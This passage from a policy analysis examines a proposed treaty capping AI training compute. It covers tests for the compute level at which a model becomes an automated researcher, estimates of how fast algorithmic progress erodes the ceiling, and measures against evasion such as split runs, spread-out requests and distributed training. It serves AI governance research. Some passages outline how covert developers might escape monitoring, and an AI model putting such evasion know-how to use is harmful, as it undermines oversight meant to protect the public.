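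Nobody knows whether that much practice would turn a strong coding model into an automated researcher. The developer might run out of good tasks first, and would need other chips to run the experiments those tasks involve. But the limit would certainly allow a serious attempt. The limit applies to each run separately, so unless the technical body added successive runs together, a developer could stop just short of 10^23 and start another run. Someone who thinks existing models are close to the line should probably worry more about the 10^23 limit than about 10^24.

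### Tests that would narrow the range

The most useful evidence would come from models that differ only in training compute. A developer could train a series at 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP with the same methods and similar data, and compare them with an existing model of about 10^26. Since a run at MIRI's ceiling costs around a million dollars, the three new models would cost about $11 million, a small sum for a government considering closing off much of an industry. Each model should then attempt the same unpublished entry-level research projects, with the best tools and post-training available.

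Failures in these tests would be more informative than passes. Scholefield and colleagues report an argument by the researcher Righetti that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes may still be unable to do harm in practice. The figure to look for when setting a ceiling is therefore the training compute of the largest model that clearly fails.

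If the 10^25 FLOP model failed nearly every project and the 10^26 model completed half of them, the line would lie between the two. A ceiling of 10^25 would be low enough today, but allowing for two years of better methods would lower it to about 10^24. This matches MIRI's ceiling and requires no assumption about superintelligence. If the 10^24 model did well, MIRI's ceiling would be too high. If even the 10^26 model failed badly, governments could allow runs of about 10^25 FLOP and still expect to stay below the line when the treaty took effect.

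The same projects could show which gaps in the FLOP count matter most. Researchers could test each model with 1,000 tokens of reasoning and then with 100,000. They could compare a small model distilled from the best available one with an equally small one trained only on human writing. They could also take an open model and spend the full 10^23 FLOP on training it for research. If the further-trained model passed and the original failed, governments should lower the post-training limit before they debate the ceiling. These results would soon go out of date. Scholefield and colleagues note that Heim and Koessler would revise compute thresholds as often as every couple of months.

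Some of these tests could produce an automated AI researcher, which the ceiling is meant to prevent. A government would have to run them in a secure facility and destroy or guard any small model that passed, because a small automated researcher would be the easiest to copy and the cheapest to run.

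## How long a ceiling holds while AI does research below it

A fixed ceiling gets weaker as researchers find ways to train equally good models with less compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes AI progress to compute, algorithms and data, and a cap on training compute limits only the first. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that even a cap below the size of current training runs would not pause AI. Existing models could make the ceiling weaken faster, because MIRI's treaty and most similar proposals would let people keep using them.

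### What AI could do below the limit

A company that kept a strong coding model from before the treaty could ask it for changes to a training method and try each one on a small network. A test using 10^20 FLOP could train a network of 300 million parameters on about 55 billion tokens. Sixteen H100 chips at half their rated speed would finish it in three and a half hours, so a single site small enough to escape monitoring under MIRI's draft treaty could run about 2,500 such tests a year. The draft bans this research but doesn't require approval for runs of this size. If one of the changes also worked in larger networks, anyone who knew about it could train a better model within 10^24 FLOP.

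The old model could also write training data for a new one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most of the gains that people usually credit to algorithms. If so, AI could make the ceiling less effective just by writing clearer explanations and better exercises.

New models start a long way behind the best existing ones, but the time they need to catch up is only part of the problem, because existing models can also be improved. In the treaty's first month, a better way of prompting an existing model, or of training it further within MIRI's lower limit of 10^23 FLOP, could produce an AI system more capable than any before it.

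### How fast the compute requirement falls

The figure of three times a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 200 results from language models published between 2012 and 2023 and measured how well each model predicted two standard collections of text. The pre-training compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. The estimate leaves out post-training, which has become much more important since 2023.

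Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured something closer to practical ability. They combined 38 benchmarks into one scale and placed 179 models on it. They compared models within families that differed only in size to see how much extra compute alone improves a score, and attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better methods. They estimated that the compute needed for a given score falls about sixfold a year.

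The estimated yearly factor ranges from 1 to 50, mostly because the data covered only three model families, all from Meta. The two older families imply a factor of four or five a year and the newest implies 20, a difference the researchers could not explain. They also excluded distilled models, so the estimate leaves out one of the cheapest ways to catch up. Under the central estimate, scores would still rise by about 0.3 points a year if training compute stopped growing, compared with 0.55 points for the actual frontier. On those figures, a ceiling with no limits on research would slow progress by less than half.

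The highest estimates are for catching up with models that already exist. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the least compute anyone had used to reach each of a series of benchmark scores from 2023 to 2025. That compute fell by a median of 16-fold a year, and by about 60-fold a year in an average that gave more weight to the scores with better data. These figures include post-training and distillation. The author forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

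*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports results for individual scores that range from about 2 to 30,000 times a year, which one reader took as a sign that the method was unreliable. The reader also suspected that two models with unusually wasteful training, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had caused the high figures. The author left them out and still got a median of 16 and an average of 44, and the reader withdrew that objection. The method still has other problems, because developers increasingly train models for the benchmarks themselves, and newer models often use more compute when they answer, which a total of training compute doesn't include.

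Even so, the reader agreed that a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed to match an existing model was too low an estimate. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The reader expected someone to match its benchmark index score a year later with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a 13-fold fall, and put an 80% chance on a figure between 6 × 10^22 and 10^24. That date has passed, so anyone with compute estimates for this year's small models can test the forecast, provided they use the same version of the index.

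### How long the gap lasts

Grok 4 took about 500 times as much training compute as MIRI's ceiling allows. If the compute needed to match it falls by a factor *r* each year, a gap of *G* closes in ln *G* / ln *r* years. With *r* at three, a 500-fold gap closes in about 5.7 years. If AI doubled the pace of research, each year would bring two years of progress, so *r* would be nine and the gap would close in 2.8 years. METR's estimates for Anthropic suggest a doubling is no longer far-fetched.

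| Yearly fall in compute needed | What the estimate measures | 500-fold gap closes in | With research at double the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues) | Pre-training compute for a given accuracy in predicting text | 5.7 years | 2.8 years |
| 6 times (Ho, Denain and colleagues) | Training compute for a given combined benchmark score | 3.5 years | 1.7 years |
| 16 times (MIRI, median) | Least compute used to match an earlier model's score | 2.2 years | 1.1 years |
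| 60 times (MIRI, weighted average) | Least compute used to match an earlier model's score | 1.5 years | 0.8 years |

The gap to the best models of late 2026 may be closer to 4,000-fold, which would add about two years at a factor of three per year, or about six months at a factor of 60 per year.

Once the gap closes, a new model at the ceiling would be about as good as Grok 4, which people can already use. The danger begins when legal models overtake the existing ones. Progress might then slow, since developers would no longer have a stronger model to copy. For example, they might close the 500-fold gap in 2.2 years with 16-fold gains each year, then take another 2.1 years with threefold gains each year to get the equivalent of ten times more compute. If the threshold for automated research were at that level, the ceiling would have lasted a little over four years.

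All these figures assume that the past is a good guide to research under a ceiling, and there are strong reasons to doubt this. Researchers found many past improvements through large experiments, which a ceiling would forbid. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), progress may have been only 20-fold over ten years for runs of 10^16 FLOP, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the field. But sixteen H100s can perform 10^16 FLOP in about a second, and MIRI's limits are far higher, so this finding is weaker evidence that those limits would hold than it first appears.

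Past progress also depended on a fast-growing workforce. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that the number of staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, while efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold. On those figures, doubling the total research ever done roughly doubles efficiency. If annual research stopped growing, efficiency would improve only about sixfold in five years, compared with a hundredfold at the old rate. A ceiling might then hold for many decades, even without a ban on research.

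Existing models could supply the missing growth in research effort. To maintain the historical rate of progress for five years without new hires, AI would have to expand that effort about 70-fold. An increase that large might be possible for labour but not for experiments, and nobody knows how far labour can replace experiments. How long a ceiling holds depends far more on this than on whether the historical rate was three or six.

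Progress may also come in jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer. By extrapolation, that one change cut the compute needed for a large 2023 training run by a factor of 352, far above the 7.2 that Scher and colleagues cite. A change of similar size during a halt would remove almost the whole 500-fold gap. Negotiators should therefore treat the years in the table as rough averages and expect the gap to shrink less evenly.

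### Shrinking clusters and scattered sites

Scher and colleagues point out that the clusters inspectors have to watch would shrink at the same rate. With a threefold improvement each year, 5.3 chips would match 16 of today's after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three. To keep the same protection, inspectors would have to monitor single chips within three years at that rate, within about 19 months at six times a year, and within a year at 16 times. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

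Someone cheating could also use distributed training, in which many small sites each work on a different part of the data and exchange updates over a network. MIRI's draft prohibits this, since it treats chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are. But an inspector who found one small site might be unable to show that it belonged to a larger network.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulation of illicit distributed training networks. Because of the results, MIRI would now require any site with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast chip memory, the amount on sixteen H100s, to register, even if its chips are slow. MIRI says this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and forces a cheater to use five times as many sites. The simulation extrapolates from published experiments to networks much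 larger than anyone has tried, so these figures are uncertain.

According to MIRI, a secret network of that kind would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and any of those technicians might report it. Purchase records could reveal chips going to companies with no obvious use for them. Inspectors who found one site might trace its traffic to others, although the owners could disguise the traffic. Detection gets harder as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, a network that needed 27,000 sites would need only 1,000 three years later, and far fewer technicians would be in a position to report it.

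### Banning the research

A ban on algorithm research would address the cause of the erosion, but it would have to be very effective. For a 500-fold gap to last thirty years, the compute requirement could fall by a factor of only 1.23 a year. If it normally falls by a factor of three a year, the ban would have to prevent about four fifths of progress. If it normally falls by a factor of six, the ban would have to prevent almost nine tenths, and more if AI was speeding up whatever research continued.

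Stopping publication would help a ceiling hold longer, but not indefinitely. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that a meaningful part of the efficiency gains stays inside the companies that make them, so methods already spread more slowly than people often assume. But *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that developers with little compute eventually catch up with the frontier unless shared progress falls to zero.

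Scher and colleagues would interview researchers, track their jobs, and station American and Chinese auditors in organisations that used to do AI research or whose current work resembles it. The precedent they cite for the tracking is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. Signs of evasion would include specialists who leave their jobs and can't account for their time, and an unfamiliar method in code that a developer submits for approval.

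These checks suit a field in which only a few thousand people can do the important work. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences and that millions have basic technical knowledge. If existing models let some of those people do useful algorithm research, inspectors would have far too many people to monitor. The ban also has to cover data, which is difficult because hospitals, schools and software companies produce good training data in their ordinary work.

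The AI Futures Project raises the gentler possibility of encouraging methods that work well only in large training runs. Such methods would help legal projects under Plan A but be useless to a small covert project. They would have little value under MIRI's treaty, because legal runs would be small too.

### An approved list of methods

MIRI's list of approved training methods covers runs above 10^22 FLOP. If inspectors enforced the list perfectly, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be no better in the treaty's tenth year than in its first, unless officials had added methods to the list. Other new methods could help only in covert runs and in runs below 10^22 FLOP, which is 50,000 times less compute than Grok 4 used. If new methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, it would be 9.8 years before a 10^22 FLOP run could match Grok 4, compared with 5.7 years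 for a 10^24 FLOP run. If they cut it 16-fold each year, it would be 3.9 years compared with 2.2.

The list therefore gains useful time, and evasion should be fairly easy to see in the results. With methods frozen, inspectors could use scaling laws to predict how well a model of a given size should do. A model that did much better would suggest that its developer had hidden a new method in the code or used unusually good data. Inspectors could ask to supervise a smaller training run to find out which.

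The list does not cover prompting and other techniques that leave a model's parameters unchanged, because the draft's definition of training methods excludes them. The commentary would also restrict research on inference algorithms. But people share prompts in ordinary conversation, and a better prompt works immediately on every copy of an old model, so the treaty's technical body could do little more than watch for the effects.

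### Keeping AI out of the research

Governments could also require companies to make their models refuse requests to design better training methods. In the simplest case, where AI doubles the pace of research, a perfectly effective rule would make the ceiling last 5.7 years instead of 2.8. The rule wouldn't restrict human research. It would be more valuable alongside a ban, because once most human researchers had stopped, research effort would grow mainly through AI.

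A company that hosts a model can look for accounts that request many small changes to training code and report the results day after day. But a careful user would spread the requests over several accounts or describe the work as something else. A user who runs a downloaded model on private chips leaves no records with any company. Governments would then have to find the chips, hear from someone involved, or notice the method when somebody used it. So the rule seems worth having mainly for the strongest models, whose developers have not published the parameters.

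### Lowering the ceiling on a schedule

If people can't stop the erosion, governments can lower the ceiling to match, as Miotti's 2023 draft proposes. If the ceiling fell by a factor of three each year, 10^24 FLOP would become 3.7 × 10^22 after three years. It would reach 10^22, which sixteen unmonitored chips could easily perform, in a little over four years, or in 2.6 years if it fell by a factor of six each year. A ceiling below that would be very hard to enforce.

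If governments lowered the ceiling threefold a year but methods improved sixfold, the effective compute of permitted models would still double every year, growing 32-fold in five years. If governments lowered it too quickly, they would outlaw useful models unnecessarily. MIRI's draft leaves open how fast to lower the ceiling. Its technical body can propose changes at any time, but full review conferences take place only every three years. In that time, methods would improve 27-fold at a threefold annual rate and 216-fold at a sixfold rate.

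Because the United States and China must both approve any lasting change, a disagreement would leave the ceiling where it is while methods improve. It would be safer to schedule cuts to the ceiling in the treaty and require both countries to agree before skipping one. Then a deadlock would leave the limit too strict, which governments could correct later.

A schedule would probably also lead developers to rush in applications just before each cut, and to try more often to split one large run into several. Inspectors could catch the splitting by keeping a running total of the compute used for each model and everything derived from it, but they would have no total for a model trained in secret.

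### A rule for ending the limit

An exit rule can't slow the erosion, but it affects what people do while they wait. Finke examined eight international agreements or groups of agreements, including the START nuclear treaties and the Biological Weapons Convention, and found none with terms specifying which achievements would end it. Most set time limits or let members withdraw. Finke judges possible rules mainly by how accurately they track the danger, then by how much freedom they leave governments and how easily everyone can tell whether the conditions have been met.

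Progress in safety research and in society's defences would be the most accurate criterion for raising the limit, but experts disagree about what would be enough. A period without AI accidents would be easier to verify. However, anyone who wanted to prolong the halt could cause an accident deliberately, and safe use of old models is weak evidence that new ones are safe. Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation works out the conditions for raising the limit. If governments can't agree on those conditions within the five years, they may extend the agreement for two years or let it lapse.

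At the lowest of the main estimates, a 500-fold gap would last 5.7 years, which is close to the five-year term. At six times a year, new models would overtake the old ones about 18 months before the term ended. Finke's proposal mostly covers when to loosen a limit, but a ceiling that erodes this quickly also needs a rule for tightening in the meantime.

A known end date also lets developers spend the agreement's last years preparing for it to lapse, as Finke acknowledges. If they quietly improved their methods a hundredfold and then regained the use of data centres capable of 10^26 FLOP runs, their first models could be equivalent to runs of 10^28 FLOP with the old methods. Warning signs would include new orders for chips and electricity, and the rehiring of research staff. MIRI's treaty has no end date, which gives developers less reason to prepare but may make a government that loses patience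 more tempted to leave.

Finke would let members withdraw with four months' notice, while MIRI's draft requires twelve. Four months is roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members could respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. But the short notice period would also leave the remaining members little time to react to a withdrawal. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. That seems the better choice for a treaty that covers nearly all the world's chips.

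### Checking whether erosion has stopped

The technical body's tests of permitted models could give false comfort. If developers kept to the approved list, those models would stay at the same level however much secret research took place. Inspectors would learn that the list was working, but they wouldn't know how much better a covert model might be.

A more informative check would be to have a small team search for improvements in a secure facility, with help from the best existing models. On the treaty's first day, the team would train a reference model with 10^23 FLOP. Every six months, it would try to match that model's performance with less compute. If it still needed nearly the full amount after several years of serious effort, erosion would have almost stopped. If it needed only a third after one year, erosion would be continuing at its old rate, and governments would have to lower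 both the ceiling and the limit on unmonitored chips. The team's methods would be dangerous to publish, so its members would need the same supervision as weapons scientists.

Slow algorithmic progress is hard to detect quickly. At a factor of 1.23 a year, the fastest rate at which a halt could last thirty years, the compute needed would fall by only 19% in the first year, which could easily be due to luck. After three years it would have fallen by 46%, a much clearer sign of progress. Sudden advances are another reason to wait before drawing conclusions, because a design as important as the transformer could follow several years without progress.

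The technical body could also keep an unchanged copy of an old model and test it regularly with the best available prompts and tools. Since the parameters would stay the same, any improvement would have to come from better ways of using the model. This test would cost very little, and it would measure the part of the erosion that a training limit can't prevent.

Outside the facility, the strongest evidence would be small models of unknown origin. If a model that fits on a few chips appeared online and beat every earlier model of its size on unpublished tests, somebody would probably have continued the research. Statistical monitoring could help detect a wider trend. In simulations by Ho, Denain and colleagues, the method usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it raised a false alarm in 38% of cases when the pace had not changed. The method relies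 on a steady supply of new models, which a halt would reduce, so inspectors would probably have to wait longer for a weaker signal.
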